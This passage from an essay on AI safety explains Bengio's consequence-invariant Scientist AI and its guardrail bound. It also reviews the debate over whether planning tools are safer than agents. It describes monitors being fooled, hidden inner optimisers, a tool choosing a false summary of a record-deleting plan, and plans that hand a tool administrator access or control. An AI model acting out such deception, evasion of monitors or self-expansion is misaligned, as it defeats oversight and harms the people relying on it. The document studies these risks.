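In consequence-invariant training, developers never reward or select a model for what its answers cause in the world. This restriction covers the training objective, every update to the network and the choice between saved versions. For example, developers couldn't release three versions and keep the one whose forecasts were most accurate, because that version might have done well by influencing events. They could, however, record what happened and use it as ordinary data to train a later predictor. The predictor may also learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on this ability.

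MONA still rewards each step according to an overseer's approval. Consequence-invariant training removes that approval too, so it does not reward the predictor for pleasing anyone.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. The definition uses relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a question before and after any such relabelling. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. They prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant.

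Bengio and colleagues give an example of what consequence invariance rules out. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor publishes the probability of an upward move, and any figure it publishes between a quarter and three quarters becomes the true probability. The predictor could steer the number to +5 by publishing high probabilities whenever it is below five and low ones whenever it is above. Consequence invariance forbids this, because −5 is the mirror image of +5 and the predictor would have to steer equally towards both. It does allow steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries there are, a caveat that Bengio and colleagues call critical but do not analyse. Outcomes that matter to people, such as a laboratory getting more computing power, may have no mirror image.

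### The bound on dangerous predictors

If training reached the exact posterior, and the guardrail worked well with it, the system would be safe. Real training stops earlier, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to stop at a dangerous predictor. They count a predictor as dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. They then sort all possible predictors into bands according to J, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

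probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Before training, when the networks' settings are random, some fraction of the networks in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad limits how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. If training at most triples it, C_bad is 3. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and an average over the bands can't be higher than that.

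Suppose, for illustration, that one random network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, so R_shell = 10⁻⁹. If training can multiply that fraction by up to 1,000, then C_bad = 10³ and the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻⁶. But if C_bad = 10⁹, the bound is 1, which even training that produced a dangerous predictor every time would satisfy. How much assurance the theorem gives therefore depends on how strong the reasons are for believing that both factors are small.

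Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes healthy users ill. To allow this, the predictor would have to misjudge about 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They offer this figure only to convey the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

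But a neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent. It assesses similar conversations using similar features, so one mistake, such as treating constant reassurance as harmless, could cause thousands of errors together. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility when they write that dangerous predictors might not be rare if harmful errors coincide with changes that J hardly penalises. R_shell is also hard to measure for accurate networks, where it matters most. A random network almost never predicts well, so nobody could collect a sample of accurate ones to see how many are dangerous.

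Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if something that guides it, such as the size of the prediction errors, happened to correlate with danger. This is a good reason to expect less enrichment than under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give a value for C_bad, and they acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

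### What the argument assumes and leaves out

The bound needs support from several assumptions about what the predictor learns. Bengio and colleagues suggest ways of testing most of them.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Facts explain the data better than a mere list of who said what | "X is true" comes to mean "people say X" | Ask about the same claim in both forms, and read the explainer's statements |
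| The factual form keeps its meaning where there are few verified facts | The predictor confidently misreads questions about people and society | Reword or translate questions and compare the answers |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band (small R_shell) | The bound is too high to be useful | Search for dangerous predictors within a band |
| Training doesn't concentrate on them (small C_bad) | The bound is too high to be useful | See whether the features that guide training also predict danger |
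| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Answers that are acceptable one by one add up to serious harm | Check each harm and each way of using the system |

The tests are better at refuting the assumptions than at confirming them. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would show that R_shell is large, but finding none might only mean that the search was poor. The paper also gives requirements for contextualisation but no complete algorithm.

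The guarantee covers only harm that comes from goals hidden in the predictor. It doesn't cover misuse by people, errors caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on the predictor, groups of interacting predictors, or data that someone has chosen in order to cause harm. It also relies on the posterior's estimates of danger. If the data contain no evidence that a new chemical is toxic, the posterior won't reflect the hazard, and a predictor that approves the chemical still counts as safe.

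Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally when its training has taught it to answer as a person would. Scientist AI expresses its hypotheses in the same language as its data, so people can ask about a hypothesis in factual form, but not about knowledge in the network that never takes the form of a statement.

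LawZero told the public that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports the narrower claim that training towards the posterior helps with both. A predictor that gives every statement a probability of 50 per cent is consequence-invariant but useless, and a guardrail with a very cautious threshold will withhold many good answers.

### Goals that arise inside the predictor

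Critics of oracles have long worried that a system trained only to predict might still develop a goal. Training could unintentionally produce an inner optimiser, a process within a large network that searches for ways to achieve its own aim. It might predict well nearly all the time and misreport risks only when that served its aim.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would leave traces. Either its aims would appear in the explainer's statements, where people could find them, or it would have to distort many safety judgements in a coordinated way. Such distortions would move the predictor away from the posterior, so J penalises them, and the bound already counts predictors of this kind among the dangerous ones. This answers the charge that they overlooked inner optimisers but doesn't show that inner optimisers are unlikely, because someone who thinks training tends to produce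 them also thinks C_bad is large.

The posterior could contain a model of a malicious agent, for example as the best explanation of some suspicious records. Bengio and colleagues answer that modelling such an agent is different from being one. If the evidence pointed to a hidden malicious agent, an honest predictor would assign a high probability to the harm that agent might do, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

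Wiblin also questioned whether a factual form learned largely from mathematics and programs would work for psychology or politics. He said it might carry over well or fail completely. Bengio thought that if it failed, the predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, as an honest system should when it doesn't know. That failure would be safe, but it might make the predictor useless on the questions people care about most. His answer doesn't cover a worse possibility, in which "X is true" comes to mean "well-informed people say X". The predictor could then be confident and wrong wherever well-informed people were.

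### Guarding other systems

Companies could use LawZero's predictor as a guardrail for an existing agent, so LawZero doesn't need to build an agent itself. The predictor would estimate the harm from each action the agent proposed before the agent took it, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high.

Companies already monitor their agents, usually with a small classifier or a large language model. Bengio thinks a clever agent may easily fool the classifier, and that the language model, though harder to fool, may share the agent's faults because it has been through the same kind of training. Wiblin believed Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. He thought a differently trained monitor would have some value as an independent judge, even if it were less intelligent.

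Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent it watches because it specialises in predicting harm. This is hard to reconcile with his criticism of small classifiers. He also said that no guardrail can withstand a fully adversarial system, since every neural network makes mistakes and a determined opponent will find them. He presents the guardrail as a way to reduce risk and gain time while LawZero works on something better.

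Little evidence has been published so far. In the interview, Bengio mentioned early experiments in which LawZero fine-tuned existing open models (gave them some further training). Most of them did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, which makes it hard to tell whether LawZero's training itself reduces a model's ability. He suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. He planned to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. He also planned to fine-tune larger models and see whether they became less deceptive.

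In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a Scientist AI prototype. The only experiment it described tested whether models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect artificial disturbances to their internal activity, an ability relevant to whether a model can tell that it is in training. In July, LawZero (2026) had announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

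### From predictor to agent

Bengio also wants to build an agent from the predictor. A scaffold would use the predictor to estimate the probability that each possible action, in the current context, would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and then take the action with the highest probability.

Suppose the company's system finds that a password has expired while it is copying invoices. To use invented numbers, the predictor might estimate that requesting a new password has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding without harm, and that using a colleague's saved password has a 15 per cent chance because it would probably break a rule, so the system would request a new one.

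The system would then be following Karnofsky's procedure for an agent, even if the predictor inside it has no goals. The plan puts more emphasis on agents than earlier accounts did. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described a Scientist AI that, given two equally good theories, would average their predictions and have no incentive to run an experiment to decide between them. A month later Bengio described an agent that would choose experiments by how much they were likely to reveal, subject to the guardrail. He said his earlier talks had put too much emphasis on the system without goals, when the world was demanding agents.

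A system that compares thousands of possible actions and chooses the highest-scoring one may choose an action that the predictor has rated too highly. Bengio worries most about an action-choosing system trained separately from the guardrail, because it could learn where the guardrail goes wrong. He would train one network to do both jobs and to avoid pushing hard for success where its estimates of harm are uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the scaffold would reject actions for which that estimate was low.

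Those estimates of trust could be wrong too. Bengio said the safety guarantee doesn't formally depend on them, because an argument like the one for the predictor shows that the agent is extremely unlikely to achieve a difficult and harmful goal. He made this claim in an interview, and the July paper doesn't cover agents. He expected that the agent would more likely take years than months to develop.

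### Cost and timing

Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double computing costs, because a company would have to train two models. Bengio agreed, but expected a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size. It would use the same kinds of network and the same raw text, and only the objective and the treatment of the data would change. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments. Bengio thought that would pay for a proof of concept, but a full-scale model would cost billions.

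He also expects Scientist AI to reason better than present models, because it must break its arguments into statements that it can check, and because causal explanations tend to remain accurate when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it made models more capable. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to existing models. The mathematics has since been published, but it doesn't compare the two kinds of model, which would require head-to-head experiments.

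A good design may still come too late to matter. Wiblin said many safety researchers reason that if the risk of disaster is 50 per cent and simple fixes to current systems can cut it to 10 per cent, a perfect alternative could then remove only the last 10 percentage points. Bengio replied that people can pursue both, that an alternative would cost a fraction of what companies already spend, and that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable.

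Bengio's plan is meant to produce something useful even if time runs out early. LawZero would begin with a rough guardrail, perhaps a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and work towards predictors and agents trained from scratch. Bengio admits that fine-tuning loses the mathematical guarantee, which applies only to a predictor that starts from random settings. If companies need something soon, LawZero can offer them a monitor, but they would have to judge its honesty from experiments, as they do with their current models.

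## The case that a planning tool can be as dangerous as an agent

Like the agent Bengio hopes to build, a plan proposer may pick an option that it has overrated, but it leaves people to act on it. Some critics think this adds little protection, because the danger comes from a powerful search for plans, whoever carries them out. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a conversation in which one speaker says that the problem lies in how difficult the search is, and that it is a mistake to locate it in the AI that decides or acts.

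### What the short description leaves out

In 2012, Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that a plan proposer might turn out to be the best design, but that it was neither simple nor obviously safe. He thought the dangers would appear once someone tried to write the program, even though "a program that shows plans instead of carrying them out" sounds harmless in English.

Karnofsky's procedure compares every possible action, which no program could do for a plan of any size. If the company moving its database could carry out each of 1,000 steps in just two ways, it would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plans to compare, or about 10³⁰¹. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky said he would build it on a standard method called A* search, which always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

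f = g + w × h,

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If w is 1 and h is never too high, the method finds the cheapest route. Programmers often set w above 1 to save time, and the route may then cost up to w times as much as the cheapest. Which route the driver gets depends partly on the details of the algorithm.

Harder problems have no good estimate to guide the search. Anyone can count the moves in a solution to a Rubik's cube, yet it took researchers 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. A plan proposer that solved such problems better than people would also have to do original research and write programs. Its answers would then reflect both what the user wanted and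 which inventions were easiest to find by search.

Yudkowsky said a planning tool needs four components that nobody had explained how to build. It must work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without trying them all, and explain the plan. An agent also needs the first three, so he thought the same specialists would have to build either system. If the tool never rewrote its own code, they could skip only one part of the work. He also rejected the idea that software naturally gives advice rather than acting, since a car adjusts its fuel mixture without first suggesting the change to the driver.

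Explaining a plan is harder than it sounds. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move, the true reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers might therefore require plans that people can understand, but the program would then have to model its users and choose explanations for their effect on users' beliefs. If the designers score only the final outcome, a false explanation that leads people to a good outcome will score well. If they score the accuracy of people's expectations, an answer can score well by causing what it predicts. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and is told that death is certain. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the answer true and ends the disease at no cost.

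Karnofsky replied that programmers had repeatedly dealt with such difficulties by building good interfaces. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve film recommendations. The entry blended 107 algorithms and was hard to interpret. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had interfaces that showed why it made its recommendations, and had used them to improve it. Even if he was right, recommendations are an easy case because a team can compare thousands of predicted ratings with real ones, while a company moves its database only once.

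This exchange supports Yudkowsky's claim that a plan proposer needs careful design. It doesn't show that a carefully designed one would be as dangerous as an agent. Showing that would require a more specific account of how the plans go wrong.

### When the tool summarises its own plans

People are unlikely to see what is wrong with an efficient plan just by reading it. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong expected a superintelligent tool to propose running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, and readers would need a summary to understand where these steps led. The designers must then give the tool a rule for choosing summaries. Armstrong considered requiring that people later agree the summary was good, but he thought this rule shared a weakness with any rule based on readers' reactions.

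Suppose the company wants all its records in the new system, and the tool ranks each combination of plan and summary by the share of staff it predicts will approve of it a year later.

| Plan | Summary shown to staff | Real value to the company, out of 100 | Staff who approve a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every record over three weekends | "All records will move, with about 40 errors to fix by hand" | 90 | 70% |
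| Copy this year's records, then delete the rest and every list of what they contained | "This year's records will move and the rest will be lost" | 20 | 5% |
| The same deletion plan | "All records will move, with no errors" | 20 | 95% |

The tool would choose the last row. The deletion plan with a false summary beats the honest plan because it also destroys the evidence that would have changed people's minds. In Armstrong's most extreme case, the plan turns the tool into an agent that alters human minds until everyone agrees that the summary was good.

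Designers could try to define a good summary without mentioning anyone's reaction. Armstrong objected that a plan could then sacrifice whatever the definition left out, such as people's freedom to run their own lives. He concluded that the rule for summaries plays the same role as an agent's utility function and is just as hard to get right. People can't get it right by comparing sample summaries either, because they don't know what each one summarizes. They could train the tool on toy problems and make spot checks, which he thought better than releasing an agent but still a weak safeguard.

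The company is in a better position than this, because it can check the summary by counting the rows in both systems. The argument is strongest where people have no independent way to check the tool's output, and how often that happens is partly an empirical question.

Armstrong argued that a tool able to predict when people would stop a plan would favour plans that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. An agent could carry out a plan to kill people one at a time, but human staff following the same plan would become suspicious after the first deaths, so the tool would rank it low. One of his readers noted that the tool would also discard many terrible plans, because plans that people refuse to carry out achieve nothing. Which effect dominates depends on whether the search more easily finds plans that people would endorse if they fully understood them or plans that merely look good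 to them.

Both effects disappear if the tool scores plans without regard to how people will react to reading them. The killing plan could then appear openly at the top of the list, where people could reject it. Karnofsky seems to have had this version in mind, but the designers still have to produce an honest summary of a plan too complicated to read.

Other readers suggested making the tool's reasoning visible, with weaker AIs monitoring stronger ones and people monitoring the weaker AIs. Drexler similarly proposed having some services look for faults in the plans of others. In the database case, one critic could search every plan for deletions while another checked its costs. This helps as long as the critics make different mistakes from the proposer. It helps much less if the company keeps requesting new plans until one passes, because that tends to select plans whose faults the critics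 can't detect.

### Efficient plans that enlarge the tool's role

Armstrong extended his argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), where "want" is figurative. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the best plan is the one that uses those resources most effectively. The tool is itself one of the resources, and if it is highly intelligent, it is probably the most useful one. So for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal.

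In the database example, the staff might need 500 hours to follow a plan of 1,000 steps. Another plan might need only five hours of their work, because they would give the tool an administrator's password and let it finish the job. If the tool ranks plans by how little human work they need, it will rank the second plan above the first. A plan could also put the tool in control without an explicit instruction to do so, by having the staff copy its software into another program or return for advice so often that the tool is in effect running the move.

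Some plans of this kind are innocent. A complete plan for winning a chess game would have to cover every reply the opponent might make, and there are too many to write down. The sensible plan is to make one move, see the reply and ask the tool again. Returning to a tool for advice is therefore no sign of a plot, and people would find it hard to tell when frequent consultation had become control by the tool.

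The argument applies only if the tool is useful for the task, which excludes most present software. A route planner can't convert invoices, so no good plan for the database would give it a larger role. A general language model could do much of the work, so it meets this condition well. The tool's search must also be able to consider plans that involve the tool. One reader of *Tools want to become agents* thought this would require the tool to reason about modifying itself. Much less may be enough, since a model trained on text about language models can recommend using one without any information about its own workings.

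*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* illustrates this with a story about a text predictor that has no goals, no memory and only a few seconds' worth of planning. Its user wants a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the same model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The model can write this without a secret motive because the prompt describes it as a language model, it has learned that language models can write code, and using one is a good way to get things done.

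In the story, the user reads the program and doesn't run it. The essay also describes what could have happened if the user had run it, from a crash or a pile of unwanted orders to a growing collection of programs that reorganise themselves to get more paperclips. As a thought experiment, it can only make these steps plausible. Developers now wrap models in loops on purpose, without needing a model to suggest it. The essay does concede to defenders of tools that the user would have found it harder not to run the program if an intelligent agent had been trying to get it run.

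A tool could propose what a competent person would suggest instead of searching for the plan that would work best. A database engineer's plans are sometimes bad, but in ways that other engineers recognise, and a good imitation would carry roughly the same risks. This is a strong reply for ordinary work, but it has limits. Engineers themselves now suggest giving jobs to AI, so an imitation could too, and imitation won't produce a plan far better than any engineer's. If the company generates thousands of imitated plans and keeps the one with the best predicted result, it is again searching for the plan that works best.

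### Whether designers can ban such plans

The obvious remedy is to forbid any plan that gives the tool a larger role. One reader of *Tools want to become agents* thought that an instruction to "do X and stop" already did this, because a tool that became a permanent agent would not have stopped. Another participant answered that a tool can stop as soon as it has suggested a plan, even if the plan turns it into an agent after it stops. The first reader still saw no problem, since Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells.

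The Google Maps example works because a route can contain only roads. If the company's plans can contain only a few operations, such as copying a table, counting its rows and switching off a server, then no plan can hand the job to the tool, and the designers don't have to define what handing it over would mean. If a plan can be any text or program, they have to define what they are forbidding. A rule against running the tool again would permit running a copy under another name. A rule against using any AI would exclude much of the software the company relies on. A limit on how often a plan can consult the tool would still permit a single consultation in which the tool made every decision.

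Such rules would still catch the open request for an administrator's password, and staff could refuse others that they recognised. A complete ban would need a general definition of limited impact, and the participants in that discussion disagreed about whether one was necessary. The more freedom a tool has to compose plans, the more the ban depends on such a definition.

### Explanations that the search did not choose

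Armstrong's tool chooses its summaries along with its plans, so designers might have a separate program write the explanations. Suppose an AI looks for the text that would lead to the most colonisation of Venus at the lowest cost. It compares persuasive arguments as well as technical proposals and predicts the effects of each, so it acts on the world through its readers. The separate program then explains why the AI chose that text. The AI still predicts results as if people would see only the text, so it hasn't chosen the text and explanation together for their effect on readers.

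This weakens the AI's influence over its readers, but it doesn't change the plan. The search may have picked wording that would persuade anyone who read the plan without the explanation. A hand-written explainer isn't designed for this particular text, so it may fail to undo that effect if the plan is very persuasive.

It may also explain the wrong thing. Suppose the company's tool scores plans by their cost and by the number of errors that staff will report. A truthful explanation of why the deletion plan won would be that it is cheap and leads to few reports. The explanation wouldn't include the lost records, because they never affected the score. A better explainer would list everything the plan changes, whether or not the score counts it. This would improve safety, because the staff could then reject the plan. But to get a good plan, they would still have to improve the scoring rule,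 as the designers of an agent would.

### How the danger depends on the search

All these arguments become stronger as the tool compares more plans. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in 10,000 is harmful but scores higher than every sound plan. If the tool picks the best of N plans drawn at random, the probability that it picks a harmful one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ.

If one in 10,000 possible plans is harmful but scores well, a random draw of 10 plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a plan. The chance is nearly 10 per cent with 1,000 plans and over 99.99 per cent with 100,000. A search guided by the score would usually find one in fewer tries. The chance depends as much on the fraction of such plans as on the number of tries, so designers can compensate for a wider search with a more accurate score, up to a point.

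Searching only among short or familiar plans is therefore less dangerous, because the tool has fewer chances to exploit an error in the score and people can more easily understand the plans it returns. Bengio's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also lists short-horizon planning among the ways to limit what an AI can plot.

Yudkowsky doubts that such modest plans would be enough. In a later debate with Ngo, he considered a planner that only writes plans for people to read, and one that only solves problems about imaginary situations. He granted that the second might be somewhat less dangerous, but said that someone could describe the real world to it as if it were imaginary. He also questioned what protection people provide if they copy a DNA sequence into an email to a laboratory without understanding it, since they carry out the plan just as a direct connection would. Ngo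 suggested passing on only a plan's broad outline, in the hope of leaving out the harmful details, but Yudkowsky didn't believe that anyone could separate the outline from those details.

Shah agreed that high-impact plans require dangerous reasoning, but thought human involvement still helps. A plan that people carry out can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to see where it leads, and producing such a plan takes more intelligence than producing one for a machine to follow blindly. Tools would then be safe up to a higher level of ability than agents.

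The two men also had an unusually demanding use in mind. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a tool could produce a plan powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he thought any plan that powerful would be too dangerous to trust. His argument applies with much less force to a company that wants to move its invoices to a new database, because such a company might be satisfied with the best of ten ordinary plans.

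People can also ask for facts instead of plans. The answer to "Will this script skip any invoices?" doesn't depend on what the staff decide to do about it. In the discussion of Bengio's summary, one participant said that an agent's outputs are dangerous because it selects them to bring about a result, even when people try to prevent it. A system that selects answers for their truth lacks this property, leaving aside self-fulfilling predictions. Another participant replied that people will ask what code to put in a robot and then use that code.

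Bengio accepts a version of this objection. He warns that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action. Factual questions can have the same effect, but more slowly. If the company asked for the likely result of each of 100,000 plans and chose the best, its staff would be doing the search themselves, with the same risk of choosing a plan whose predicted result was too favorable.

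The argument therefore applies most to tools that propose plans for open-ended goals. It applies less to tools that answer questions, depending on what people ask and how they combine the answers. It applies least to tools that carry out narrow tasks. For example, a program that converts one table searches only among ways of converting that table, and if the one it scores highest is wrong, the mistake can affect only the records the program has permission to change.

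A strong search can also be fairly safe if it has little information about the world. One of Armstrong's readers proposed an AI that proves theorems given only a set of axioms, the statement to prove, its own code and a description of an idealised computer, with its memory wiped after each problem. However hard it searched, it wouldn't learn that it had users to mislead. Another reader thought that it wouldn't change the world until people gave it some information about physics, and that it could become very dangerous once they told it enough about the Earth and humans.

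## The case that tools will be turned into agents

A tool that is safe at release may not stay a tool for long. In May 2011, in his email exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to make Karnofsky's planning tool act on the world by adding a main loop. He meant a few lines of code that repeatedly use the tool's predictor to find the best action and then take it. He had already imagined such a program using the predictor to find which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The predictor needs no goal of its own, because the programmer writes the goal into the loop.

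### A main loop around a predictor

Written out, the program is short:

```
repeat until someone stops the program:
    data = observe()
    for each action in propose_actions(data):
        outcome = predict(data, action)
        score[action] = value(outcome)
    execute(the action with the highest score)
```

Karnofsky's tool already contains the middle part of this program, which chooses an action, but it works from fixed data and stops after displaying its choice. The loop adds fresh observations, a command that carries out the action, and repetition.

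Because the program runs in a loop, it can do more than follow a script. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, from the blog Second Thoughts, gives the example of a flight-booking script that gets stuck or buys the wrong ticket once the airline changes its booking procedure. The looping program checks the situation after every action and can change its next step, which makes the program as a whole goal-directed.

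The loop is short because its functions do the difficult work. Suppose a company uses such a loop to move its database. The prediction function has to estimate what will happen if the program takes an action, which is different from estimating what usually followed that action in past records. Most companies switch off an old server only after copying everything, so in the records a shutdown usually precedes a good result. A predictor that has learned only this pattern would expect a good result from a shutdown on the first day, before the data has been copied, and the loop would shut the server down.

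The value function has to give credit for preparation. Requesting a new password moves no invoices, so a loop that counts only the invoices already moved will never request one. The program also needs a way to generate promising actions, since it can't try them all, and it needs passwords, money or machinery to act with. Above all, it must be reliable. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and one failure ruins the job, the whole move succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it almost never succeeds. A loop can recover from mistakes it detects, so it also needs a way to detect them.

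Karnofsky answered Tallinn's question with "Probably though not definitely." He was unsure because a program that can only send packets of data might not accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. He knew the usual reply, that a superior intelligence would work out how to overpower humans just as humans worked out how to kill elephants, and he thought it was probably correct.

By the end of his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky thought they disagreed more about how people would use a particular sort of AI than about computer science. He expected that people wouldn't connect a tool to something that could act unless they were very confident this was safe. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. Tallinn thought rival groups would be under enormous pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for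 humans. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it mattered much, because the first group to have such a tool could use it to take control of the world before any rival caught up.

According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, a single instruction can turn a planning tool into an agent: keep thinking of actions that make some goal more likely, and carry them out. Little does separate a good planner from an agent, but removing this loop turns the agent back into a tool. Whether people add the loop depends on what they gain from it.

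### Speed and the cost of reviewers

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools because they act. The economic half of his argument starts from what customers want. A driver, for example, would rather arrive without having driven than get good advice about the route.

People who approve each step also slow everything down. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when engineers speed up only part of a process. If people account for a share h of the original time and the machine's share becomes s times faster, then

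overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading program's decisions, so speeding up the rest can't make the program more than twice as fast.

The gain from removing people therefore grows as the machine improves. Suppose the company's computers need ten hours to convert its tables and its staff need ten hours to check them. Dropping the checks halves the total time. If the computers then become 100 times faster, the job takes 10.1 hours with the checks and six minutes without them.

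"Advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, is good evidence that human help can turn from an advantage into a handicap. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters contributed a lot by choosing among the moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, and people now mostly help by preparing openings. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so players could see when they had stopped helping. A company may not know whether its reviewers prevent more errors than they cause.

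Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. Drexler regarded agents as optional, and Amdahl's law does not make them necessary. Still, a firm may feel it has little choice but to use them if its rivals have dismissed their reviewers.

The same pressure can make a tool goal-directed while its output looks unchanged. YouTube once chose recommendations by predicting the next video a person would watch. Its engineers then used reinforcement learning to choose recommendations for their later effects on what people watched, though users still saw a list of videos. The lead researcher called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Gwern doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is purely a tool. Google presumably tests different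 versions on its users to increase their use of the service, and it collects data on traffic that its own directions have altered. He suggests that the service and this testing together have evolved into an agent with a hidden reward.

### Learning by choosing what to measure

Gwern also argues that freedom to act improves a system even at answering questions. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He adds that a neural network can do better by choosing which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run.

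His best-known example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. That made it about as good as a professional player. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that none of those games had reached. The need to learn by acting is even clearer for a robot arm. A record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the record could never learn to grip. It has to try its best movement, see what happens and try a better one.

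A small problem shows how much a system can gain by choosing its own measurements. A threshold lies somewhere on a line of length 1, and each measurement reveals whether it is to the left or right of the measured point. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, the system can start in the middle, discard the half that doesn't contain it, and repeat. After n measurements the remaining interval has length 2⁻ⁿ, and since 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.00098, ten measurements are enough.

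Random measurements do much worse. After n of them, the gap that contains the threshold has an average length of about 2/n, so it takes about 2,000 measurements to reduce that average to 0.001. Most of them add no information because they land outside the gap. After the first 1,000, the gap is about 0.002 long on average, so the next random point has about a 1 in 500 chance of landing inside it.

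| Precision | Repeated halving | Evenly spaced points | Random points, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 9 | About 20 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 999 | About 2,000 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 999,999 | About 2 million |

Spacing the points evenly in advance saves only about half the work. Nearly all the gain comes from choosing each measurement based on the last result. More generally, Gwern writes, citing a 2010 survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε can fall from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). This result is for a toy problem with perfect measurements. Gwern also mentions realistic experimental designs, where gains of 50 per cent or more are possible, which is useful but far less than a factor of 200.

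### What a fixed rule can achieve

Repeated halving is a fixed rule. Suppose the company has a million old invoices in order of date, and at some unknown point the accounts department changed its date format. A tool that always opens the middle invoice of the remaining range will find the change within 20 look-ups. An engineer can read the rule in a minute, prove that it stops, and see that it does nothing except open invoices. The company could even have the tool name each invoice and let a clerk open it. Choosing measurements well reduces the number needed, so approving every one takes little effort.

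Many of Gwern's statistical examples work in the same way. A sequential medical trial can stop early if the results are clear, and researchers can write the stopping rule before the first patient enrols. A multi-armed bandit method divides tests among several options, giving more to those that do well, using a formula that people can inspect. These examples show that adapting to results is valuable, but not that a system needs a free choice of actions to do it.

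A fixed rule works as long as its designers know which measurements are possible and what form the answer will take. If the accounts department had changed its date format and later changed it back, halving could miss both changes. In research, the hard part is often inventing the measurement or noticing that the question was wrong, and nobody can write a short rule for that. Designers can let a neural network learn how to choose, but then they can no longer inspect the rule and can only restrict the actions it may select. AlphaGo's training shows that such restrictions needn't hurt performance. The program explored freely but could only place stones on a simulated board, and the finished system could still serve as a tool that suggests moves.

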